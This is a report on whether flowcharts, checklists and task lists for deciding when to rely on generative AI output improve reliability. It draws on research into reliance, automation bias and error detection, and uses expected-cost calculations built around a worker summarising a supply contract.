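# Do Simple Rules for When to Rely on AI Output Work?

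## What a triage rule for AI use is, and what it means for one to work

A triage rule for AI use is a short set of questions or criteria that sorts tasks, or finished outputs, into "rely on the AI", "check first" or "do not use". Universities and employers publish these rules as decision aids (flowcharts, traffic lights and checklists), mostly for generative AI, meaning chatbots and similar systems that write text or code on request. People want these rules because chatbots do much office work well but some of it badly, and the bad answers tend to be as fluent as the good ones.

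An office worker might want a chatbot to write a one-page summary of a forty-page supply contract, instead of reading it herself, to find out what her company owes and how it can get out. To decide whether to do this, she could use a flowchart by Aleksander Tiulkanov, which *AI basics*, an Australian Catholic University (ACU) library guide, reproduces in words. The first question is whether it matters if the output is true. If it didn't, she could go ahead at once, but it does. The second is whether she has the expertise to verify that the output is accurate. A no would mean "unsafe", but she has handled supply contracts for years and answers yes. The third is whether she is able and willing to take full legal and moral responsibility for inaccuracies she misses. She thinks she is, so she may use the chatbot, provided she checks its output.

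None of the three questions is about how likely the chatbot is to get a supply contract wrong. The verdict depends almost entirely on how well the worker thinks she can catch a mistake.

### Reliance and how it goes wrong

Reliance means acting on an AI output. The worker relies on the summary when she sends a cancellation notice by the date it gives, whatever she feels about chatbots. Trust is a feeling, and people can rely on advice they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts her bank adviser but follows the advice because it is her best option. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with how often they followed its recommendations, leaving about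 four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A staff survey on attitudes to AI is therefore weak evidence of what the staff do with it.

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. The distinction comes from older research on automation, where Parasuraman and Riley wrote of "misuse" and "disuse" in *Humans and Automation*. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A chart that only warns people against relying on AI output can reduce over-reliance simply by increasing under-reliance, and that increase is easy to overlook because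 nobody reports a good summary that went unread.

Appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones because one can tell them apart. Someone who accepts everything from a system that happened to be right all week gets a perfect score without that skill. To measure the skill, Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict. Participants who saw no explanation of the advice switched from a wrong answer 30% of the time when the AI was right, and kept a right answer 72% of the time when the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. But these participants mostly kept their first answer in both cases, and they switched about as often when the AI was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%).

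Psychologists distinguish discrimination, which is how well a person separates right from wrong advice, from response bias, which is how readily the person accepts advice of either kind. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It defines "reliance level" as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from the person's own, and it separately measures the loss from choosing the wrong occasions to do so. A chart that makes a whole office warier of AI advice shifts response bias but may leave discrimination unchanged.

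Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted how often participants accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, and ten used the before-and-after method of Schemmer and colleagues. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so their results may not apply to a contracts department.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the classic demonstration, a flight simulation in which eighty students tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments could not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events,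 and the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of these (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (commission errors).

Both can happen in the contract case. The summary might leave out an indemnity clause, and the worker never looks for one. Or it might give the wrong notice period, and she uses it even though the contract is open in the next window. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

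### Before the task, and after the output

Some triage rules help a person decide whether to use AI for a task, and others help them decide whether to accept its output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define over-reliance to include both delegating a decision that the person should have made and accepting an output that is wrong.

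A worker knows different things before and after using a chatbot. Beforehand she has the contract, the purpose and some general idea of what chatbots are good at. Afterwards she also has the summary, which she can check against the source, but having a confident answer gives her less reason to look for another. Tiulkanov's chart applies before use, yet to answer its question about expertise she has to predict how well she will do afterwards. There is some reason to doubt such predictions. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without explanations and 37.7% of the time when it came with them. A contracts specialist may do much better with contracts, but if she does no better, she will miss most of the chatbot's errors.

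Published charts often cover more than reliability, which is whether the output is good enough to act on. They may cover privacy, since the contract may be confidential and pasting it into an outside service may be a breach even if the summary is flawless. They may also cover permission, and OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* advises people using ChatGPT at work that their company's rules come first. In schools and universities the worry is often learning, since a student who hands in a chatbot's excellent essay has not practised writing one. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a single instance, from a lasting dependence that can wear away skills even when the outputs are fine. The rest of this report considers only reliability.

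### The chain that has to hold

For a triage rule to improve reliability, four things must be true together:

1. The rule's classes match where the AI really fails.
2. People put their tasks in the right class.
3. People follow the verdict.
4. The result beats what they would have done without the rule.

Matching the classes to the failures works only if the failures have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI's errors are purely random and nobody can detect them, the best policy is to follow the AI always when it does better on average than the person and never when it does worse, so sorting tasks adds nothing. Even where there is a pattern, the task's label may be too broad to show it. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) had four language models extract 41 types of clause from 510 commercial contracts and compared the results with expert annotations. Among the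 clauses that the models correctly reported as present, the content was wrong in 65–74% of cases for obligations and numerical terms, but in only 29–35% for dates and other terms about time. The models also missed between 4.5% and 18% of the clauses that were there, an error that a reader of a summary cannot see. The scoring was strict (a clause without its exception counted as wrong) and newer models have since come out, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs today, but the gap between the types is still useful. It suggests that "contract" is too coarse a class for a triage rule if the notice date is fairly safe and the indemnity isn't.

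Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, found that accuracy depended instead on how usual the contract term was. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and had models predict it from the rest of the text. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when it was idiosyncratic. These figures don't transfer to the office worker, because summarising a visible clause is a different task from predicting a missing one. Still, if a chatbot's summaries also tend towards what contracts usually contain, her risk depends on how unusual her contract is, and she may not know that until she has read it.

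The user has to sort each task and then follow the verdict. The chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes bad choices partly to operators misjudging the value of the automated or manual option, and partly to their not recognising that they have both options. The second cause is a problem for any triage chart, because a worker who opens the chatbot out of habit never gets to the first question. A worker who does reach a verdict of "unsafe" may still use the chatbot if it is five o'clock and the summary is due at six.

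A triage rule can look sensible and still produce worse results than having no rule. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) counts a person as over-reliant only when they trust an AI that performs worse than they would have alone. By that definition, an AI's weakness on some tasks is not automatically a reason to avoid using it for them. Arbel and Hoffman's models did far worse on idiosyncratic terms than on normal ones, but still did better on them than every human group. Practising lawyers recovered 59% of the hidden terms overall. A rule against using AI for unusual terms would have correctly identified the models' weakness but made the predictions worse. Guo and colleagues' standard is that people working with an AI should do better than both always following the AI and always following the human. This standard becomes harder to meet as models improve,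 because always following the AI then gives better results.

### The four possible outcomes

A failure task is one on which the AI's output would be wrong in a way that matters. Each task falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the rule permits relying on the AI and whether the task is a failure task.

| | The AI would do the task well | The AI would fail in a way that matters |
|---|---|---|
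| **The rule clears the task** | Useful clearance | Missed failure |
| **The rule flags the task** | False alarm | Caught failure |

"Check first" counts as a flag here, though it protects the user only when the check succeeds. The detection rate is the probability that a person who checks a wrong output notices that it is wrong. It depends more on the person and the task than on the chart.

Sensitivity is the share of failure tasks that the rule flags (the right-hand column). A rule that flags 15 of 20 failure tasks has a sensitivity of 75% and misses five. Specificity is the share of tasks the AI would do well that the rule lets through (the left-hand column). Judging a rule takes both figures, because "never use AI" has perfect sensitivity and "always use AI" has perfect specificity. The base rate is the share of all tasks in a setting that are failure tasks. When it is low, most of the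 tasks that even a decent rule flags are false alarms.

The table requires a clear line between success and failure, which generative AI often doesn't provide. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language model outputs can be partly correct. A summary may be right on eleven points and wrong on the twelfth, which is harmless if the worker only wants to know whom to phone but damaging if she is about to give notice. Somebody has to decide what counts as a failure for each purpose before counting failures.

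### Three standards of "working"

"The chart works" can mean that its verdicts are accurate, that people comply with it, or that it leads to better outcomes.

Accuracy means high sensitivity and specificity when the rule is scored against a reference standard, which is an independent judgement of whether the AI's output was good enough. Compliance means that people consult the rule and follow it. Better outcomes means that people using the rule make fewer serious errors, or produce more good work for the same effort, than comparable people without it. Medical researchers separate similar questions when they test clinical decision rules, checking a rule's accuracy on new patients before measuring whether using it helps patients.

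An aid can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Skitka's students with the aid made many more omission errors than those without it, which alone would be a reason to remove it. But they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, averaging 88.67 against 83.68. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the missed events are, since the score weights all events equally and some matter more than others in a cockpit. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%, so the net effect on patients depends on how often the support is wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that research on AI advice often conflates how people rely on a system with how good their decisions are.

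An organisation can easily make the same mistake. The worker's company could log how many of its staff open the flowchart before pasting in a contract, find that nearly all of them do, and report success. To learn whether the flowchart led to fewer wrong notices, it would have to count the wrong notices sent by these staff and by a similar group who never had the flowchart.

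## The rules in circulation and how they were made

Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer who works on AI and data policy, drew the flowchart from the contract example in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. UNESCO reprinted it that year in a guide to ChatGPT for universities, and university libraries still host it. Royal Roads University in Canada took its copy from the UNESCO guide and warns that the chart doesn't cover all the risks. Capilano University, also in Canada, offers it as a guide to deciding whether to use AI at all.

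The chart's three questions, about truth, expertise and responsibility, lead to one of three endings. Two are "safe" and "unsafe". A user who answers yes to all three questions reaches the third, which is easy to misread as permission. In the copy that ACU hosts, using ChatGPT is then only "possible", and the user must "verify each output word and sentence for accuracy and common sense". This is a demanding "check first" verdict. To check every sentence of a summary against a forty-page contract, the office worker would have to read most of the contract, which she wanted to avoid.

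Later versions weakened or dropped that instruction. Université Laval's *Est-ce que je peux utiliser un robot conversationnel?*, a French adaptation, keeps the three questions, but its last box says only that the user may use a chatbot. *Safe use of AI Tools in a university environment* (Rouleau-Dick, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023), from Åbo Akademi in Finland, adds questions about data protection, bans any use of AI in grading or decision-making, and reduces the final instruction to "heightened attention" to inaccuracies. So someone giving the same answers about the same task would have to check every word under Tiulkanov's version but could go straight ahead under Laval's. In the terms of the four-cell table, Tiulkanov's version flags the task and Laval's clears it.

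### An early objection

In February 2023 the Austrian computer scientist Peter Purgathofer wrote that the chart was dangerously oversimplified. Among other complaints, he thought ChatGPT was never "safe" if the word includes privacy, because he didn't trust OpenAI with what people type into it. Even if "safe" is only about the result, he argued, the first question assumes that every output is either true or false. That assumption fits the height of the Eiffel Tower but not a song ChatGPT wrote in the style of Nick Cave, which Cave disliked and Purgathofer thought was probably just bad. Purgathofer also doubted that anyone can take "full responsibility", although he agreed that people should answer for AI-generated text as if they had written it themselves.

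The privacy complaint is fair but has nothing to do with reliability. The complaint about truth is more damaging, though Purgathofer slightly misdescribes the problem. Truth doesn't matter in a song, so the user answers no to the first question and ChatGPT is "safe". Purgathofer thinks the chart breaks at that question, but the answer is clear, and the problem is that the user may need the song to be good. A chatbot can also write a tactless email, or a project plan that leaves out the hardest step, without saying anything false, and someone who takes the first question literally would treat both as safe. Replacing "true" with "good enough for the purpose" would fix this, but then users could answer no for hardly any task, and nearly everything would depend on their ability to check the output.

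### Later charts and lists

Alloprof's *Decision Tree*, a 2026 poster from a Quebec organisation that helps children with schoolwork, has five questions:

1. Can I explain what generative AI adds to my task?
2. Can I be sure I'm not entering confidential or personal information?
3. Can I keep my agency and avoid depending on the technology?
4. Am I prepared to fact-check the content and identify any biases?
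5. Am I using AI responsibly and transparently?

A user who answers yes to five questions gets a "green light". Only the fourth question is about wrong output, and it covers only willingness to check. A student may be willing to check but unable to spot a mistake. The green light also requires users to be confident that they have made the right decisions, a condition that an overconfident user would meet.

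Wichita State University's *Generative Technology Decision Tree* is mostly about learning. The user first decides whether an assignment assesses original thought, interpretation or personal reflection. If it does, the user considers whether the technology would replace the effort that produces learning. If it doesn't, the user considers whether the technology could help to organise, clarify or visualise information. If it could, the process ends and the use is classed as "appropriate", subject to acknowledgment and the instructor's guidance. The user considers privacy, bias and academic integrity only if it couldn't. A student who wants a chatbot to turn protected data into a graph would therefore get permission without reaching the privacy question, which should have ruled it out. No step covers whether the output is likely to be accurate.

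Professional bodies more often publish lists of tasks already sorted by whether AI suits them, so users only have to find their own task. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) is for judges in England and Wales, among others, and their staff. Its "potentially useful" tasks are summarising large bodies of text, suggesting topics for presentations, and administrative work such as composing emails and transcribing meetings. It doesn't recommend AI for legal research, because AI is a poor way to find new information that the judge can't verify independently, or for legal analysis, because "current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". A summary can help judges find their way around a bundle of evidence, but they must still read the underlying documents themselves.

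The Government of Canada's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work* (2024) is a one-page list for public servants. They can use AI for tasks such as drafting, initial research, summarising and analysing documents, and help with computer code. They can't use it for legal and policy advice, for fact-checking, or as the only source of information for an important business decision. The page also tells them not to generate material they lack the expertise to verify, and not to use AI for tasks that research shows it does badly, "such as arithmetic and tasks involving nuanced or emotional language".

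These lists don't always agree. The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, which a newer framework replaced in January 2024, gave research on an unfamiliar topic as an example of appropriate use. A civil servant might ask how a country measures its greenhouse gas emissions, then verify all the facts against other reliable sources. The judiciary recommends against much the same use when the topic is law. One reason may be that a wrong precedent in a judgment does more harm than a wrong figure in a briefing. The two bodies also seem to mean different things by verifying. Civil servants could look up the facts afterwards, whereas judges are supposed to use only material they would already recognise as correct.

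### Five kinds of question

Most of the questions and list entries that bear on reliability are of five kinds.

| Kind of question | Example | What the answer helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Is this arithmetic? Is it legal research? | Whether the AI will be wrong |
| Stakes | Does it matter if the output is true? | How much harm an error would do |
| User's expertise | Do you have the expertise to verify the output? | Whether the user will notice an error |
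| Ease of checking | Is there a practical way to test the output? | Whether the user will notice an error, and how long that takes |
| Acceptance of responsibility | Will you take full responsibility for missed inaccuracies? | Who gets the blame |

Only the first kind predicts AI error, and only if the people who wrote the list knew where AI fails and have kept the list up to date. Keeping a list up to date is hard. The Canadian entry on arithmetic dates from September 2024 and is now out of date. The judiciary's remark about unconvincing reasoning may predate the document it appears in. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Judicial Guidance* (2025), the notice announcing the October 2025 revision, describes changes to the glossary and to the advice on bias, hallucination and confidentiality, but none to the lists of tasks.

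Some entries that look like predictions of error were written for other reasons. The old UK guidance barred civil servants from using public chatbots to write a paper on a new policy position or to analyse a dataset for a government paper, while acknowledging that the tools could technically do both. The ban existed because civil servants would have to type in confidential plans or data, so it doesn't help someone with a secure tool decide whether to rely on the result.

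The UK Government has since removed most of the predictions about what AI does badly from its list of uses to avoid. The list in its *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, from January 2024, had six entries. One covered work that needs high accuracy, because generative AI is "optimised for plausibility rather than accuracy". Another covered specialist areas with little training data, such as those that use legal or medical terminology. The UK Government (2025) replaced the framework with its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, where the list has only two entries, fully automated decision-making and high-risk applications, both of which concern how much is at stake. The update log gives no reason for the cut, though the newer document covers all kinds of AI. Hallucination and lack of domain expertise still appear in a separate list of limitations, so a civil servant who reads only the uses to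 avoid will not learn which tasks AI does badly.

*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) accounts for ageing in its chain of questions for people who design student assessments. The second question is whether generative AI can already do the intended work and how long that answer is likely to hold. If it can, the assessment may no longer show what a student can do alone. The same question would suit a triage rule, but somebody would have to answer it for each task and keep the answers up to date.

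Questions about stakes are slightly more useful than the table suggests. If nothing about the output matters, the task can't be a failure task and the user can safely go ahead. But when accuracy does matter, how much it matters doesn't affect how likely the AI is to be right. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Balancing innovation and accountability* (2025) presents a Cambridge guide for civil servants with four levels of use, from "foundational tasks" to "critical decisions". A scheme like this can put the most checking where errors would do the most harm, which is sensible even if nobody knows where the errors are.

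Expertise and ease of checking both affect the detection rate, but expertise doesn't always make checking easy, and some checks don't require it. A novice can check a quotation by searching for it in the original, while a contracts specialist may need most of a day to confirm that a summary has left nothing out. MIDAS's *When to Use AI in Research*, a chapter of an online handbook for researchers, advises them not to rely on output they can't check. Tiulkanov's second question is about expertise, so it would rule out the novice's use and allow the specialist's, regardless of how long checking takes.

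Responsibility is the most popular of the five. Tiulkanov devotes a whole question to it, the judiciary holds judges personally responsible for material produced in their name, and the Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* makes ownership of one's advice and decisions one of three principles. Accepting responsibility doesn't make the chatbot more accurate, though it could make the user check more carefully. As a screening question, it may select the wrong people. A careful lawyer who knows how easily she could miss a clause might say no, while a colleague who has never been caught out says yes without hesitating. An organisation may have good reasons to settle in advance who answers for a mistake, but this only assigns blame and doesn't stop the mistake from reaching the customer.

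### Four tasks, two aids

Suppose a public servant has an approved AI tool and no confidentiality problem, and tries Tiulkanov's flowchart and the Canadian list on four tasks.

| Task | Tiulkanov's flowchart | Canadian list |
|---|---|---|
| Write a condolence note to a colleague | Safe, since truth hardly comes into it | Don't, because the language is emotional |
| Add up a column of travel expenses | Possible, if the user checks the total | Don't, because it is arithmetic |
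| Find sources on an unfamiliar topic | Unsafe or possible, depending on "verify" | Allowed as initial research, unless the user lacks the "expertise to verify" |
| Summarise a supply contract to learn how to end it | Possible for an experienced user who checks every sentence | Allowed as summarising, ruled out as legal advice |

The flowchart and the Canadian list give opposite verdicts on the condolence note. The note passes the flowchart at the first step because the flowchart has no question about tone. On the Canadian list, it falls under a weakness attributed to research. Neither verdict is clearly right, because it is unclear what would count as failure. The note might be perfectly kind and still hurt the colleague if she found out it came from an AI.

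Following the flowchart for the expenses duplicates work, because the user can verify the chatbot's total by adding them up in a spreadsheet, but then she doesn't need the chatbot. The Canadian list avoids this duplication by ruling out the chatbot for this task, but its reason for doing so no longer holds.

The flowchart's answer for the unfamiliar topic depends on what she means by "verify". She can't tell from her own knowledge whether these are the right sources, so if that is what "verify" means, the answer is "unsafe". If it only means looking up each title and reading it, she can do that, and the answer is "possible". Looking up the titles would expose an invented source, but it wouldn't show her that the chatbot had left out the most important report on the subject. The Canadian list has the same ambiguity, because it permits "initial research" but forbids generating material that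 the user lacks the expertise to verify.

For the contract, the word "advice" matters more than "verify". A worker who thinks of the job as summarising would find it among the permitted uses, but if she thinks of it as finding out whether her department can leave the contract, it looks like legal advice, even though the chatbot would produce the same page.

These are deliberately awkward cases. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* gives an email inviting colleagues to a team-building event as an example of low-risk use. That email would cause little trouble under either aid, as long as the sender checked the date, but few people need an aid for it. On the harder tasks, two colleagues could follow the same aid correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

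### Where the rules came from

As far as their makers report, these aids are based on opinion, consultation and reading, not on counts of AI errors. The libraries that host Tiulkanov's chart credit him but don't explain how he chose the questions, so the chart is best treated as one lawyer's opinion. Rouleau-Dick credits seven collaborators on the Finnish version but reports no test of it. Alloprof and Wichita State don't explain how they made their charts, and the judiciary doesn't give the evidence behind its lists of tasks.

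Governments consulted more widely. For its *Playbook*, the UK Government thanks more than a dozen central departments, several universities and four technology companies that sell AI services (Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft). Its user research with civil servants identified five groups of learners with different training needs. The Canadian guide incorporates feedback from internal stakeholders and outside experts, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which wrote the Australian guidance, drew on input from across government. Such consultation is a good way to learn what staff want to do and what lawyers worry about, but a poor way to learn how often a chatbot gets an indemnity clause wrong, because the people consulted may not know.

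The Bennett Institute calls its guide "tried and tested". Its announcement says the author, Aleksei Turobov, talked to civil servants in several departments about where they need AI and how to use it, but it reports no test of whether people who follow the guide make fewer mistakes. The Canadian government comes closest to using evidence on AI performance. Its longer guide cites research to support the claim that AI is inconsistent on emotional or nuanced language. The guide also says "more analysis is needed" to determine the best uses, and calls for experiments that measure performance.

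A short web search and one query of a preprint server found no study of whether Tiulkanov's chart is accurate, whether different users reach the same verdict with it, or whether it changes what they do. These searches didn't cover medical databases and were too brief to show that no such study exists.

The makers can reasonably argue that a chart can be useful without predicting anything. Wichita State tells users to discuss their reasoning as a group, and says the goal is "not to find one 'right' answer" but to apply thoughtful judgment. MIDAS wants researchers' choices to be "deliberate rather than habitual". On this view, it doesn't matter much if two colleagues get different verdicts on the contract, provided that both stopped to think about who would check the summary. A chart like this also stays useful as AI changes. Tiulkanov's questions make as much sense now as in January 2023,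 because they contain no claims about what ChatGPT can do.

This defence suits Wichita State's group discussion better than it suits a worker alone with a deadline, who sees "safe", "unsafe" or "green light". If a chart is only meant to make people think, its makers could leave out those verdicts. The claim that a few minutes' reflection leads people to rely on AI more wisely also needs evidence, as much as a claim about the chart's accuracy would.

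## The arithmetic of a use or don't-use rule

The office worker with the forty-page contract can summarise it herself, use the chatbot's summary as it stands, or check that summary first. A good triage rule would lead her to the option with the lowest expected loss.

### One task

Times and losses are in minutes of work. Let c_h be the time needed to do the task by hand, c_a the time needed to use the AI (writing the request and waiting), and c_v the time needed to check the output. Let L be the loss from an error that nobody catches, p the chance that the AI is right, and d the detection rate. To keep the sums short, assume that work done by hand is always correct, that a checker never rejects a right answer, and that anyone who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

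With checked use, the worker spends time on both the AI and the check every time. If the AI is wrong, she either notices and redoes the work or misses the error and suffers the loss. Suppose the summary takes her 60 minutes by hand, or 5 with the chatbot plus 15 to check. Suppose also that the chatbot is right 90% of the time and that a wrong cancellation notice takes ten hours (600 minutes) to sort out.

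| Option | Expected cost | Minutes if d = 60% | Minutes if d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | c_h | 60 | 60 |
| AI, unchecked | c_a + (1 − p) × L | 65 | 65 |
| AI, checked | c_a + c_v + (1 − p) × (d × c_h + (1 − d) × L) | 47.6 | 69.2 |

If she catches 60% of errors, checked use is clearly the best option. If she catches 20%, it is the worst of the three and she should write the summary herself, even though the chatbot, the contract and the stakes are the same. Checked use becomes worthwhile above a detection rate of 37%. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode wrong advice 40% of the time, and at that rate the chatbot would save her less than two minutes.

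Checking is better than unchecked use when c_v is less than (1 − p) × d × (L − c_h). The right-hand side is the chance that there is an error and she finds it, multiplied by what finding it saves. In the example, the check takes 15 minutes and the right-hand side is 32.4 minutes at the higher detection rate and 10.8 at the lower one, so checking is better only at the higher rate.

"Use it if you can check it" is therefore incomplete advice. Someone who would find one error in five and someone who would find three in five could both honestly answer yes to Tiulkanov's question about expertise. Following his instruction to verify every word would catch more errors, but checking would take longer. If a full check took 45 minutes and caught everything, checked use would take 56 minutes, only four fewer than doing the work by hand.

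The best choice depends on how much time an uncaught error would waste, which most charts leave out. If checking catches 60% of errors, using the output unchecked takes the least time on average when an uncaught error wastes less than about five hours. Checking first is best from there to about fifteen hours, and doing the task by hand is best above that. If a wrong notice wasted 100 hours, the worker would have to catch 94% of errors for the chatbot to be worth using with a 15-minute check.

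Assuming that people make no mistakes also favours doing the task by hand. If the worker gets 5% of her own summaries wrong, her hour of work effectively takes 90 minutes, compared with 65 for unchecked use. If she also catches only 20% of the chatbot's errors, unchecked use becomes the best option.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

People are often advised to give AI the tasks that are easier to verify than to do. If the checker catches every error, L drops out of the formula, and checked use beats doing the task by hand when c_a + c_v is less than p × c_h. The advice is then right when checking is easier than doing the task by enough to make up for the request and the failed attempts.

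One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a newsletter post by a business school professor, expresses this reasoning with three quantities: how long the task takes a person, how likely the AI is to succeed, and how long it takes to request and evaluate an output. For a one-hour task with a 30-minute check, the post recommends AI only if its chance of success is "very high". That seems too strict, because if the request takes five minutes, any chance above 58% would save time on average. This threshold assumes that the checker never misses an error, which the post also assumes but doesn't state.

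Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to measured times in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts, but its work beat theirs only 39% of the time. When the calculation included reviewing every attempt and redoing those that didn't beat the expert's work, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. For the weaker GPT-4o, the figure was 0.87, which means using it was slower than working without it.

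Newer models do much better. One Useful Thing estimates that GPT-5.2, which matched or beat the experts 72% of the time, would save about three hours on a seven-hour task. But Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that even if GPT-5 had always been right, the time spent reviewing would have limited the speed-up to about 3.6 times.

*GDPval*'s formula also assumes a perfect reviewer. If 28% of attempts fall short and reviewers catch 60% of those, about 11% of all the work goes out with an unnoticed fault. Many of these faults would be minor, since experts most often rated GPT-5's losing attempts "acceptable but subpar". But they rated roughly 3% catastrophic, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

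Advice about verification is better if it covers both how long a check takes and what share of errors it finds. The contract summary passes the usual test at either detection rate, because checking it takes a quarter as long as writing it, but at 20% the test gives the wrong answer. Adding up invoices against a known bank balance would be a safer choice, because most errors would leave a visible difference.

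In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people can verify them in seconds. This is plausible, though they don't test it against other explanations, such as price. They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because firms under competitive pressure will automate it anyway. They call this kind of work the "Runaway Risk Zone".

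Checking can cost more than generating. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an article for 1.4 cents, and having an AI agent fact-check it cost about 18 cents. For the cheapest models the ratio was over 100 to 1. This doesn't refute the advice, because a user deciding whether to use AI should compare the cost of checking with the cost of doing the task by hand, and 18 cents is very little next to a writer's wages.

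### What the worker believes about the AI

So far the check has had a fixed length. In Lijo's model, the worker chooses how long to look, and each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. Checking isn't worthwhile below a certain error rate, which is 0.85% if an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to deal with later.

Above that rate, a worker who knows how often the AI is wrong and checks for the ideal length of time lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%. With a better AI, she spends less time checking, but the finished work is no more accurate. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how detection improves with checking time, and it weakens under other assumptions.

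In the model, a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does checks less and finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but she loses 33.5 minutes per task overall once missed errors are counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. If a chart has to err in one direction, it should therefore make people too suspicious of the AI.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs for wrong figures. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, 30%, it looked up figures in every brief and let no errors through. When Lijo gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The result shows how much the outcome depends on the stated error rate. It is weak evidence about office workers, because the reviewer had the relevant costs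 in its prompt and mostly did the arithmetic, which people may not do.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses both how often to delegate to AI and how hard to check its output. The best choice is always to do everything by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. Delegating half the time is never better than both extremes, because each extra bit of delegation changes the worker's payoff by the same amount. A tiny difference in the ability to detect errors can therefore change which choice is best. In the contract example, a worker who catches 36% of errors should write the summary herself, while a colleague who catches 38% should use the chatbot and check.

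A switch like this does little harm if the worker bears all the consequences, because at the point where she switches, she expects to lose about the same amount of time either way. It can do more harm when her employer bears part of the loss. Suppose a missed error loses the worker 300 minutes and the company another 300, and she catches only 20% of errors. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, she would lose 65 minutes on average by using it unchecked, so she does the work by hand in 60. If a better chatbot is right 85% of the time, she would lose only 50 minutes, so she switches. The total time lost, including the company's share, rises from 60 minutes to 95. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, and it can happen without any automation bias or misjudgement on her part.

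A use or don't-use rule works less well when the worker misjudges the AI's accuracy. Huang and colleagues simulated workers using an AI that was right 65% of the time. When the workers believed it was right 70% of the time, more kinds of worker over-delegated and did worse work than they would have done without AI. When they believed it was right 60% of the time, more did the task by hand, which avoided some harm but also gave up some of the benefit. In the contract example, the worker who catches few errors would switch from working by hand to unchecked use if she thought the chatbot was right 91% of the time instead of 90%. She would lose only five minutes on average. A good checker who put the figure at 96% would skip a useful check and lose about 17 minutes.

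These results describe a model, and there is little data to support it. Huang and colleagues show how to fit it to 38 cases read by one radiologist, and infer a detection rate of 9.3%. That figure depends on a difference of one case, since the AI alone got 14 right and the radiologist using it got 15.

### Scoring a whole rule

The value of a triage rule depends on how many tasks it sorts correctly and how serious its mistakes are. If 100 of 1,000 tasks are failure tasks, a rule with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% flags 70 of them, along with 180 of the 900 tasks the AI would have done well. Nearly three quarters of these 250 flags are false alarms. The rule clears the other 750 tasks, including 30 missed failures, so the failure rate is 4% among cleared tasks, compared with 10% overall.

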